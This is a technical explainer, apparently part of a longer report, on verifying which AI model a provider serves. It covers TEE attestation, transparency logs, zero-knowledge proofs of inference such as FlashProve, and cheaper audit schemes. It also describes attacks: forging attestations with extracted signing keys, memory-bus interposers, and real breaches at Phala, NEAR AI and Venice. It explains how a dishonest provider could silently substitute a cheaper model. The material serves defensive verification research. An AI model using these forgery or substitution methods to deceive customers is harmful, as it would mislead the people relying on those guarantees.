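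Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build often has three steps: compiling the program, packing it into a container with the other software it needs, and turning the container into an image for the TEE. All three must be reproducible. If any of them isn't, an auditor can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can agree on a program that a third party has built and checked.

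If the provider doesn't publish the code, the customer learns much less. The chip's signature shows that a program with a certain hash is running, and the provider's own signature shows that the provider approved it. Both signatures would still be valid if the program sent one request in ten to a cheaper model. The customer can tell when the program changes but not what it does. According to NVIDIA, companies that deploy models together often settle for signed and measured software without full access to each other's source code, and ask for source review or reproducible builds only when the stakes are high. Signed and measured software may be enough for partners with a contract and a right to audit, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects the provider.

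Code can be published without anyone reading it closely. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, three smaller providers that sell TEE-based inference. That 2025 audit covered dstack, a component all three use. Volunteers have done most of the other reviewing.

A provider could also publish a clean program for auditors and run a special version for one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that the provider can add to but can't quietly edit. If the customer's software accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the special version has to appear there too, where other people may notice it. The provider can still publish a bad program, but the log preserves the evidence. Logs that also keep the attestations let an auditor check months later what ran on a given day.

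### What outsiders can check in actual systems

| System | Status | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In production | Software images and a public log, but the builds are not fully reproducible |
| Google Private AI Compute | In production | Neither source code nor the compiled program |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's system | Design published in June 2025 | A paper describing the principles |
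| OpenAI Private Inference | Test with a small group of customers since November 2026 | A white paper on a companion system |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | On sale since September 2026 | Signed, logged measurements, and code that Cohere describes as open and reproducible |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software images that the servers run, so researchers can examine them. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Apple also records the keys that its servers advertise in a transparency log. This makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a special machine. But the essay adds that the builds of Apple's system, and of a similar one at Meta, are not fully reproducible, so researchers can't fully confirm that Apple's images match any source code it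 releases.

Outsiders can inspect less of Google's Private AI Compute. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), its security and privacy assurances are hard to verify because the implementation is closed-source and no compiled program is available for inspection. Attestation may still protect users from an intruder or a rogue administrator, but they mostly have to take Google's word that they are protected from Google itself.

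Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs sets out principles, and *OpenPcc* criticizes it for offering only a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. In the Anthropic design, letting customers verify the program is optional. Without that option, as their paper acknowledges, customers have to trust the model's owner explicitly. Anthropic and Pattern Labs also recommend that everyone whose secrets the program handles be able to inspect it, but customers can do so only if the source code is public. A provider could follow much of the design to protect its weights on another company's cloud and still give customers nothing to check.

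OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders are supposed to be able to verify the hardware's security. OpenAI lists the feature as an alpha and has given no date for general release.

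OpenAI's earlier white paper covers Private Safety Processing, a companion system that looks for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only their category and severity unless the customer shares more. Both systems concern who can read the customer's data. OpenAI does not promise a hash of the weights in either announcement, and a customer in the test could have perfect privacy and still get answers from a model other than the advertised one.

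Cohere offers the most complete chain of the five. The proxy on the customer's side verifies the attestation in every session, and every response comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. Cohere's approved measurements come in signed releases recorded in a public log called Rekor. At the launch on September 16, 2026, Kerner described opening the full serving stack as something Cohere planned to do, but Cohere's documentation describes the code as open and reproducibly built. A customer can resolve this doubt by rebuilding the software and comparing the hashes. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some low-level firmware from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed.

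Cohere's list of what the attestation measures includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but doesn't mention the weights. Its threat model covers someone swapping in different code, but not a different model. The measurements would cover the weights if Cohere built them into the measured image or had the measured software check their hash. A buyer who cares about the model's identity should ask Cohere whether it does either, and where to find the expected hash.

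## How can hardware attestation fail?

Customers check attestations so that they don't have to take the provider's word, but the provider often owns the machine that signs them, or at least decides who can open it. Chip makers don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical tampering by its owner. The IT company noze, in *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, points out that NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 GPU lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. AMD and Intel also exclude physical attacks on their processors' memory.

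Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that chip makers designed server TEEs for data centers, where the operator takes care of physical security, but many companies now use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, acknowledges that the recent attacks need physical access, but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

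### Physical attacks on the chips

Academic researchers published three such attacks in autumn 2025 and another in September 2026. All four use a small device fitted to the server's memory. They affect Intel's SGX and the newer systems that protect whole virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Published | Systems affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
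| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $200 |

These prices are much lower than the earlier estimate of about $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite for equipment of this kind. They built theirs from second-hand parts. Getting access to the servers is harder than getting the equipment. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind Battering RAM, suggests that an attacker could get access through a data center's maintenance staff or through government surveillance, and says the attack leaves no trace. A provider that runs its own servers already has access.

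The TEE.fail researchers extracted a key that Intel's system relies on to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurements they choose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a TEE-based network, reports that the team produced a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign a fresh report for every customer.

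A provider with a stolen attestation key could claim to run the approved serving program with the published Llama 3.1 70B weights, while using the 8B model on an unprotected machine and keeping a copy of every prompt. The hashes would still match when the customer compared them.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated much of this on dstack, the software that several smaller providers use. They ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer, so they didn't need to break the GPU. This worked because they could forge the processor's attestation, which left nothing reliable to tie the GPU to the right machine. On AMD's processors, they extracted a secret key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is a breach of privacy but not a forged attestation.

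The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers using DDRop could change protected memory on an up-to-date Intel TDX system, as well as read it, which means the TEE's integrity protection had failed. They also overwrote the measurement recorded at launch, so that a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

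The chip makers haven't changed their position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change" its view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory, so machines already in data centers will stay vulnerable. The weakness arose because designers dropped some of the safeguards in Intel's earlier chips so that server TEEs could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

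After WireTap, the provider Phala announced that it would drop SGX in favor of TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. TEE.fail, published four weeks after WireTap, then showed that TDX was vulnerable too. Phala (2025) told customers that they were still fully protected because its servers were in guarded data centers, but acknowledged that attestation proves "what is running, but not where it runs".

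Attackers may also be able to exploit that gap without forging anything. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested connections, in which the customer's software checks the TEE while setting up encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. A poorly secured machine may therefore also put customers of well-secured machines at risk. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

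### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Three cases came to light in November 2026 at companies that sell attested inference. None of them involved a physical attack.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the reseller had removed three providers and taken 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, off its list of services that promise not to store prompts. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and caught people using the secrets. Miller says one of the three providers was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs.

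The breached server at Phala was running in a developer bypass mode, so the hardware's protection wasn't in use. The attacker also needed a way in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller believes the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. Phala lost most of its business because of the incident. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after November 11.

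Phala had suffered a separate breach in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in code around the TEE, in the interface that manages customers' protected machines. An attacker used the flaw to add a malicious script to some of the machines, and the script may have read customers' secrets after the machines decrypted them.

The fault at NEAR AI was in the attested code itself. An attacker can use the weight-update feature of the serving program SGLang, mentioned in the previous section, to run code. The feature is therefore supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy also let outside requests reach SGLang's administrative functions. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used the two flaws to run code on an inference server.

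NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 an attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat history, settings and logs, for 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI states that confidential computing doesn't protect against "a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

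A customer who checked NEAR AI's attestation that week might have found nothing wrong, because the server had started with the approved program and the vulnerability was in that program. An intruder who can run code inside a TEE could in principle also replace the model without changing the measurements taken at startup. NEAR AI's report doesn't describe this happening.

Venice, which resells models hosted by NEAR AI and Phala, had a weakness in its encryption even though the hardware worked and the attestation was genuine. The customer's app sends a public key with each prompt so that the TEE can encrypt the answer for that customer alone. But the code uses a message format that puts the key outside the encrypted part, in a header that Venice's own server rewrites on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute another key and read the answers. A security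 researcher known as KTibow found the problem, and there is no report that anyone exploited it.

The Venice flaw also matters to a customer who only cares which model is answering. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so unless the TEE also signs its answers, a reseller that can swap the keys could replace the real answer with a correctly encrypted one from a cheaper model.

### What volunteer auditors caught and missed

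Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the Venice flaw, though all four had looked at the code containing it. Miller wrote one, and Juraj Bednar, a hackerspace founder, wrote two. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With a 20% chance each, all four would have missed it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The reviews were hardly independent, since Bednar wrote two, but their record suggests that one volunteer review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a system is sound.

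The volunteers came closer to finding the flaws at NEAR AI. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July, which amounted to dozens. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy shielded them from outside requests. Teemoon says its audits missed both steps of the attack, which used a bug in the proxy and a control function that could run code.

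These reviews were at least possible, because the providers publish their code and the attestations show which version is running. The reviewers look for places, which can be hard to spot, where the host could change what the machine does without the attestation showing it. According to the Ritual engineer's review, some of the configuration data that the host supplies at startup on Google Cloud can carry code, and Google publishes no signed reference values for that data. A malicious insider might therefore be able to get into a protected machine without opening the server.

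### Proposed remedies

The most direct defense against physical attacks is to run the model on protected servers rented from a large cloud company. The provider's own staff can't open those servers, so a physical attack would need an accomplice inside the cloud company. The Ritual engineer's review describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's data centers and argues that fitting a device to a live server there would be hard to do without witnesses. It calls trust in a data center's physical security the most practical option available today.

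The customer then needs proof that the machine is in that data center, which an ordinary attestation doesn't provide. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and according to the same review, anyone could run it on an Intel machine outside Google's data centers and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that the machine is its own, but the Intel attestation underneath measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system. Amazon's Nitro also signs such a statement, but it doesn't encrypt memory.

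Several projects aim to fill this gap. Intel has specified a way for data center operators to sign for the processors they control, but hadn't released the tools when the review appeared. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version, built on Google Cloud, of a system that ties the processor's attestation to evidence from a second security component, so that a provider can't combine valid attestations from different machines. An industry group also called Proof of Cloud relies on people. Its members will check where each other's servers are, according to Secret Labs, a founding member alongside Phala and NEAR. The review found that only this kind of human checking was operating. It is slow because someone has to verify every processor, and the companies doing the checking share an interest in customers trusting TEEs.

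Proof of location doesn't help if the data center belongs to the company the customer wants to check. A Gemini customer who learned that its prompts went to a real Google data center would know only that Google had physical control of the machine.

Pinning measurements, which means keeping a fixed list of approved versions in the customer's software, addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Phala. A server in bypass mode should receive no prompts if the attestation reveals the mode and the customer's own software checks it, rather than a reseller's. Pinning wouldn't have helped at NEAR AI, because the vulnerable program was the approved one. It can also prolong the danger, since the customer's software will reject a repaired version until someone updates the list.

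Independent audits are needed to find flaws in the code. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Smaller providers have far less money for security than Meta, so their software probably contains comparable problems that nobody has been hired to find. An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined, and NEAR AI released dozens of images in a few months.

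A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, which keeps people looking for flaws as the code changes. Miller knows of no private-inference provider whose bounty program covers this software. A bounty would reward work like KTibow's discovery at Venice. Neither audits nor bounties protect against a stolen signing key.

### Careless and dishonest providers

An honest provider won't forge attestations, so a valid attestation is strong evidence of what its servers loaded. If the measurements cover the weights, numerical precision and settings, a customer who pins them would discover that one server still had last month's weights, or that an engineer had switched to an 8-bit version without telling anyone. A careless provider is likely to make these mistakes, and tests on outputs often miss them. The remaining risk is that an intruder exploits a bug in the approved program. So far that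 has mainly been a risk to privacy, as no published account of such an incident describes an attacker changing the model.

Attestation proves much less when a dishonest provider owns the machines. The equipment for a forgery costs less than a month's rent on a single large GPU server, and Chuang and colleagues found that one extracted key can sign false reports for any processor, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of servers. A provider that saved money by serving a smaller model would soon recover that cost. But it would need skilled employees to carry out the fraud, and any of them could report it. It also couldn't later blame the substitution on a bug or a routing error.

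Forged reports may also be detectable, because each Intel attestation contains an identifier for the processor. A customer or auditor who keeps the reports could notice if a single chip seemed to be answering an implausible share of the traffic. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors as a defense, which would limit a forger to the keys of machines on the list.

Customers of open-weight models can also check the output tokens, which a forged attestation doesn't change. If the provider accepts a seed, Token-DiFR can detect a 4-bit model from about 300 tokens. Customers can't do this with a closed model running in its developer's own data center, so to rely on the attestation, they have to trust that the developer hasn't tampered with its own servers.

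## What does a zero-knowledge proof of inference establish, and what does it cost?

Attestation requires customers to trust a chip that the provider may be able to tamper with. A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes that requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later sends a proof that those weights produced a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method works for closed models, even when the developer owns the servers.

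Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can produce proofs for answers from a 400-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for providers to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

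### From the weights to the proof

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how a zero-knowledge proof of inference usually works. The provider publishes a commitment to its secret weights W and declares the model's architecture A, including the number and width of its layers. The customer sends a prompt x, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer y with a proof π. The customer's software then checks π against A, x, y and the commitment.

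To make the proof, the provider records the intermediate values of the run and treats every step as an equation. Suppose a tiny model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by two secret weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results to get 23. The provider proves that its committed weights satisfy 4w₁ + 5w₂ = 23 without revealing that they are 2 and 3. A large model has billions of such equations, and the proof system combines them so that the customer doesn't have to check each one.

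A provider can always produce a valid proof of a true claim, but has almost no chance of producing one for a false claim. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals, and checking it takes much less work than running the model. Cryptographers call such a proof a zkSNARK if it is also a single file that the customer can check without exchanging messages with the provider.

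A proof over the right equations would have exposed the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had modified the prompt, the proof would not have matched the input x that the customer sent. Steering vectors would have violated the equations for the declared architecture, and fine-tuning would have produced weights that didn't match the commitment.

But providers also add system prompts openly, and many keep the wording secret. The customer then doesn't know all of x, so the provider would have to commit to the hidden part as well. Proof systems differ in which components they cover. If a system leaves out the sampling step, for example, the provider can change how it picks tokens and still produce valid proofs.

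### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many of these systems are built on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a customer check a long sum with very little computation. One FlashProve proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

Take the function f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the provider claims that they add up to 9. A customer could easily check this by adding the four numbers, but a function of 30 such variables has more than a billion values to add.

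In the first round, the provider leaves x open and adds up over y only. It sends the result as a formula:

f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 5X + 2

The customer puts 0 and 1 into the formula, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. The customer then picks a random number, say 4, as the challenge. The formula gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22, so the provider has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 22.

In the second round, the provider sends f(4, Y) = 4 + 14Y. This equals 4 at Y = 0 and 18 at Y = 1, which add up to 22 as required. The customer picks another random challenge, say Y = 3, and gets 4 + 14 × 3 = 46. No variables are left, so the customer computes f(4, 3) directly. The result, 4 + 6 + 36 = 46, matches, so the customer accepts the claim.

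Now suppose the provider falsely claims that the sum is 10. The true formula would fail the first check, so the provider sends 6X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8, which add up to 10. At the first challenge, X = 4, this formula equals 26. The provider then sends 6 + 14Y, which also passes because its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 20, which add up to 26. At the second challenge, Y = 3, this formula equals 48, but f(4, 3) is 46, so the customer rejects the claim.

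The provider could have avoided detection if the first challenge had been 0, where 6X + 2 and 5X + 2 are equal. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a false formula passes for at most one challenge value. Real systems pick challenges from such a large range that a provider can't count on getting that value.

In a real proof, the function depends on the secret weights, so the customer can't compute the last value alone. The provider supplies the missing values with a short proof that they agree with the commitment, and uses random masks to keep them from leaking the weights. The customer also doesn't have to be online to send challenges. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider computes each challenge by hashing what it has sent so far, so it can't know the challenge before it has settled on a message. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

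### Matrix products and nonlinear steps

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Each entry in the product C of two matrices A and B is a sum:

C(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) · B(k, j)

If k takes 4,096 values, it can be written with 12 binary digits, so the sum over k becomes a sum over 12 variables that are each 0 or 1. The proof system turns the matrices into polynomials and picks a random point for i and j. An error anywhere in C would almost certainly change its polynomial at that point. A single sumcheck with 12 rounds can therefore check the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which ordinarily takes about 69 billion multiplications to compute.

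The model also has to round numbers, take square roots and compute exponentials, none of which is a simple combination of additions and multiplications. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the large number of these nonlinear operations among the main reasons proofs for language models take so much time and memory.

A common solution is a lookup table that lists every allowed input with its correct output. The provider proves that each input-output pair in its run appears in the table. The table needs 256 rows for an 8-bit input and 65,536 for a 16-bit input, but an exponential can be split into two smaller lookups because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

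The lookup can itself become a sum. The system combines each pair into a single number and checks, at a random X, that

Σ 1/(X + vᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + tⱼ)

Here vᵢ are the values in the run, tⱼ are the table's rows, and mⱼ is the number of times the run used row j. If the run used 4 twice and 9 once, both sides equal 2/(X + 4) + 1/(X + 9). If it used a 5 that isn't in the table, the left side would contain a term 1/(X + 5) that no term on the right could match.

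These proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model first, much as 8-bit quantization turns the weight 0.7372 into 94. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, which removes the rounding differences that caused problems for the tests in earlier sections. But most providers serve models with floating-point arithmetic, and Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IMMACULATE* that integer-only inference is inefficient on modern GPUs.

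### How the cost has fallen

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) applied lookups and a special method for the attention mechanism to language models. The project's own page at the University of Waterloo, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives a proving time of 15 minutes per inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later system, argues that zkLLM covers only particular components of inference, such as softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

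DeepProve's proofs cover every token generated in reply to a prompt. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and a customer can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over many machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

These speeds depend heavily on the setup. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software on 32 CPU threads and needed about 104 seconds to prove a 16-token context for the smallest GPT-2, or roughly nine tokens per minute. GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds. The short context probably explains part of the gap with the speeds above. Going from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs only about 1.8 times slower, which means much of the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the text.

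Other teams have worked on making proofs smaller and easier to adapt. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts a DeepSeek model into a provable version and nests proofs inside other proofs, so the final proof is the same size for any model. OpenLLM, released in August 2026, breaks inference into reusable operations with a separate proof method for each, so a developer can assemble a proof for a new architecture from existing parts.

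The startup Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding on August 11, 2026, and said it had solved the problem of practical proofs. According to noze, its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens and requires integer matrix multiplications, restrictions the company describes as temporary. Attestable labels its speed measurements, made on one H100, as alpha results.

Before FlashProve, only the open-source system VerInf had proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, which took another 17.7 hours to check.

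| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes per inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second |

By these figures, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf on the same model. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and FlashProve ran on an H100 data-center GPU. The proofs also covered slightly different tasks.

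### What FlashProve costs

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first takes about 39 minutes to compute a commitment to the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider needs to do this only once per model for roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes with the commitment, then an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request.

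Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's work grows with the smaller number. The proof also establishes that the model selected the right subnetworks for each token, without revealing which ones. The software keeps the 232 gigabytes of weights in the computer's main memory and moves them to the GPU in pieces.

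Proving requests in batches saves a great deal of time. One request takes about 58 seconds on its own, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. The cost per request is

223 / 24 ≈ 9.3 GPU seconds

for a window of 1,024 tokens. Larger batches hardly help. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, a size that FlashProve's own performance guide calls unreliable on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

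For comparison, the team ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, ordinary serving software. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time per request, or 94 times as much when vLLM was at its busiest. Ordinary processing therefore took 0.10 to 0.13 GPU seconds per request. These ratios compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input all at once. Writing an answer token by token takes more GPU time, so the ratio may be lower for requests with long answers.

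If an H100 rents for $3 per hour, 9.3 seconds cost about 0.8 cents. A customer might pay that to prove a medical or legal answer, but few would pay it for every request. A provider with a million requests a day would need about 108 H100s for proving alone, and would send its customers almost 19 terabytes of proofs a day.

A customer can check a proof without a GPU, in 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one. A business that sends 10,000 requests per day could check every proof on about three processor cores, if it had enough memory and were willing to download 188 gigabytes per day.

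MIRI estimated that proofs would be several orders of magnitude slower than trusted hardware, which now looks too pessimistic for models of this kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how the gap has narrowed in the last two years. The report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

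### How much of an answer one proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens but checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. The proof established that this token was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. Almost all the tokens counted in the speed of 110 tokens per second were therefore prompt tokens rather than generated ones.

In another FlashProve test, each proof checked every token of the reply, with no measurable increase in proving time. This is plausible because most of the proof covers the model's pass over the whole window either way. FlashProve ran at about 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens it checked. If the batches took 223 seconds as before, that comes to about 360 reply tokens per request.

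A customer should insist on the second kind of proof, which checks every token. If a proof checks only one token, a dishonest provider can use the claimed model for the first token and a cheaper one for the rest. Checking every token prevents this, and also prevents the forgery that defeats activation checks, where a provider runs the claimed model over text from another source. The proof passes only if the committed model would have picked each token, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the text first.

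Always choosing the model's top token is called greedy decoding and corresponds to a temperature of 0. Most chat products sample at higher temperatures. A proof could in principle cover random sampling too if the provider and customer agreed on a seed, as they do for Token-DiFR, but FlashProve's tests did not include this.

The 1,024-token window is a more immediate obstacle because it has to hold the system prompt, the customer's prompt and the answer. A coding agent can fill it with one file.

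Integer arithmetic causes another problem. The team converted public 4-bit weights into an integer model. A provider that answers customers with its usual floating-point software will occasionally choose a different token from the integer model when two are almost tied, and then it can't prove an answer it gave in good faith. It could serve the integer version to everyone, but that would be somewhat slower and might reduce quality. Otherwise customers have to tolerate some failed proofs, and a provider that cheats could pass off its own failures as honest ones.

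With FlashProve, the provider answers immediately, and separate hardware later repeats the calculation from a full record and generates the proof. Because the proof arrives minutes after the answer, a customer's agent may act on a tampered answer before the customer learns of the tampering.

### Whether the software matches the theorem

Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, and so much cryptographic code would be hard to audit by hand. The team therefore used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. 杨 reports that Lean makes up 95.2% of the published repository.

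Pogorelec explains that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what the paper means. The release includes a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, which provably accepts only the claims that the theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof. In a dispute, a customer could run the Lean verifier.

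No part of the prover, the program that makes the proofs, has been formally verified. This should worry the provider more than the customer, because a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever program produced them, but a bug in the prover could leak information about the weights.

Anthropic describes its FlashProve release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). No provider has yet announced that it will send customers zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

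### Cheaper schemes with weaker guarantees

A provider can avoid most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires if the customer accepts weaker evidence that is still hard to fake. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only a few of them.

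The commitment uses a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the values, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. To reveal one value out of a million, the provider sends that value and about 20 other hashes. The customer can use these to recompute the final hash. The customer picks random paths through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks the values along each path.

The researchers compared their scheme with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B.

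| | zkLLM | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 388.3 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 1.7 megabytes |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The scheme is faster than a zero-knowledge proof but provides less certainty. It relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate values, which tests confirmed for Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier. Three methods of faking the values failed, but another might work. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

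If a forgery shows up on only 1% of paths, checking one path will usually miss it, but checking 100 independently chosen paths will catch it 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anchuri and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for repeated audits of providers that face a penalty if caught.

Another protocol uses two competing servers. If they disagree about an answer, the customer repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step where the servers differ, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The customer then checks only that step. This gives the right answer as long as one server is honest, but the developer of a closed model would have to let a second company run its weights.

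*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from systems that already hide the customer's prompt from the servers that process it, and uses that secrecy to make cheating harder. One of its two protocols is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass of Llama-2-7B. According to the paper, this approach doesn't offer the same guarantees as zero-knowledge proofs. The speedup matters mainly to customers who want private inference anyway, because hiding the prompt itself takes a lot of computation.

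### Proving a random sample

The customer can also keep the strong guarantee and ask for fewer proofs. The provider answers every request as usual and promises to prove any answer on demand. If it diverts a share α of requests to a cheaper model, and the customer picks N answers at random, the chance that none of them is a diverted one is (1 − α)^N. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider, the customer needs

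N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

At 9.3 GPU seconds per proof, the provider's work is small.

| Share diverted | Proofs needed | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours |

The number of proofs depends on α, not on traffic, so a provider with a billion requests per day needs no more proofs than one with a million. At FlashProve's rates, a provider that proved one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to its GPU time.

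The odds hold only if the provider fixes its answers before it learns which ones the customer will check. The customer must also treat a missing proof as a failed one, because otherwise the provider can decline to prove the requests it diverted. A sample drawn from all customers' traffic is unlikely to catch a provider that cheats only one of them, so a large customer should draw its own sample.

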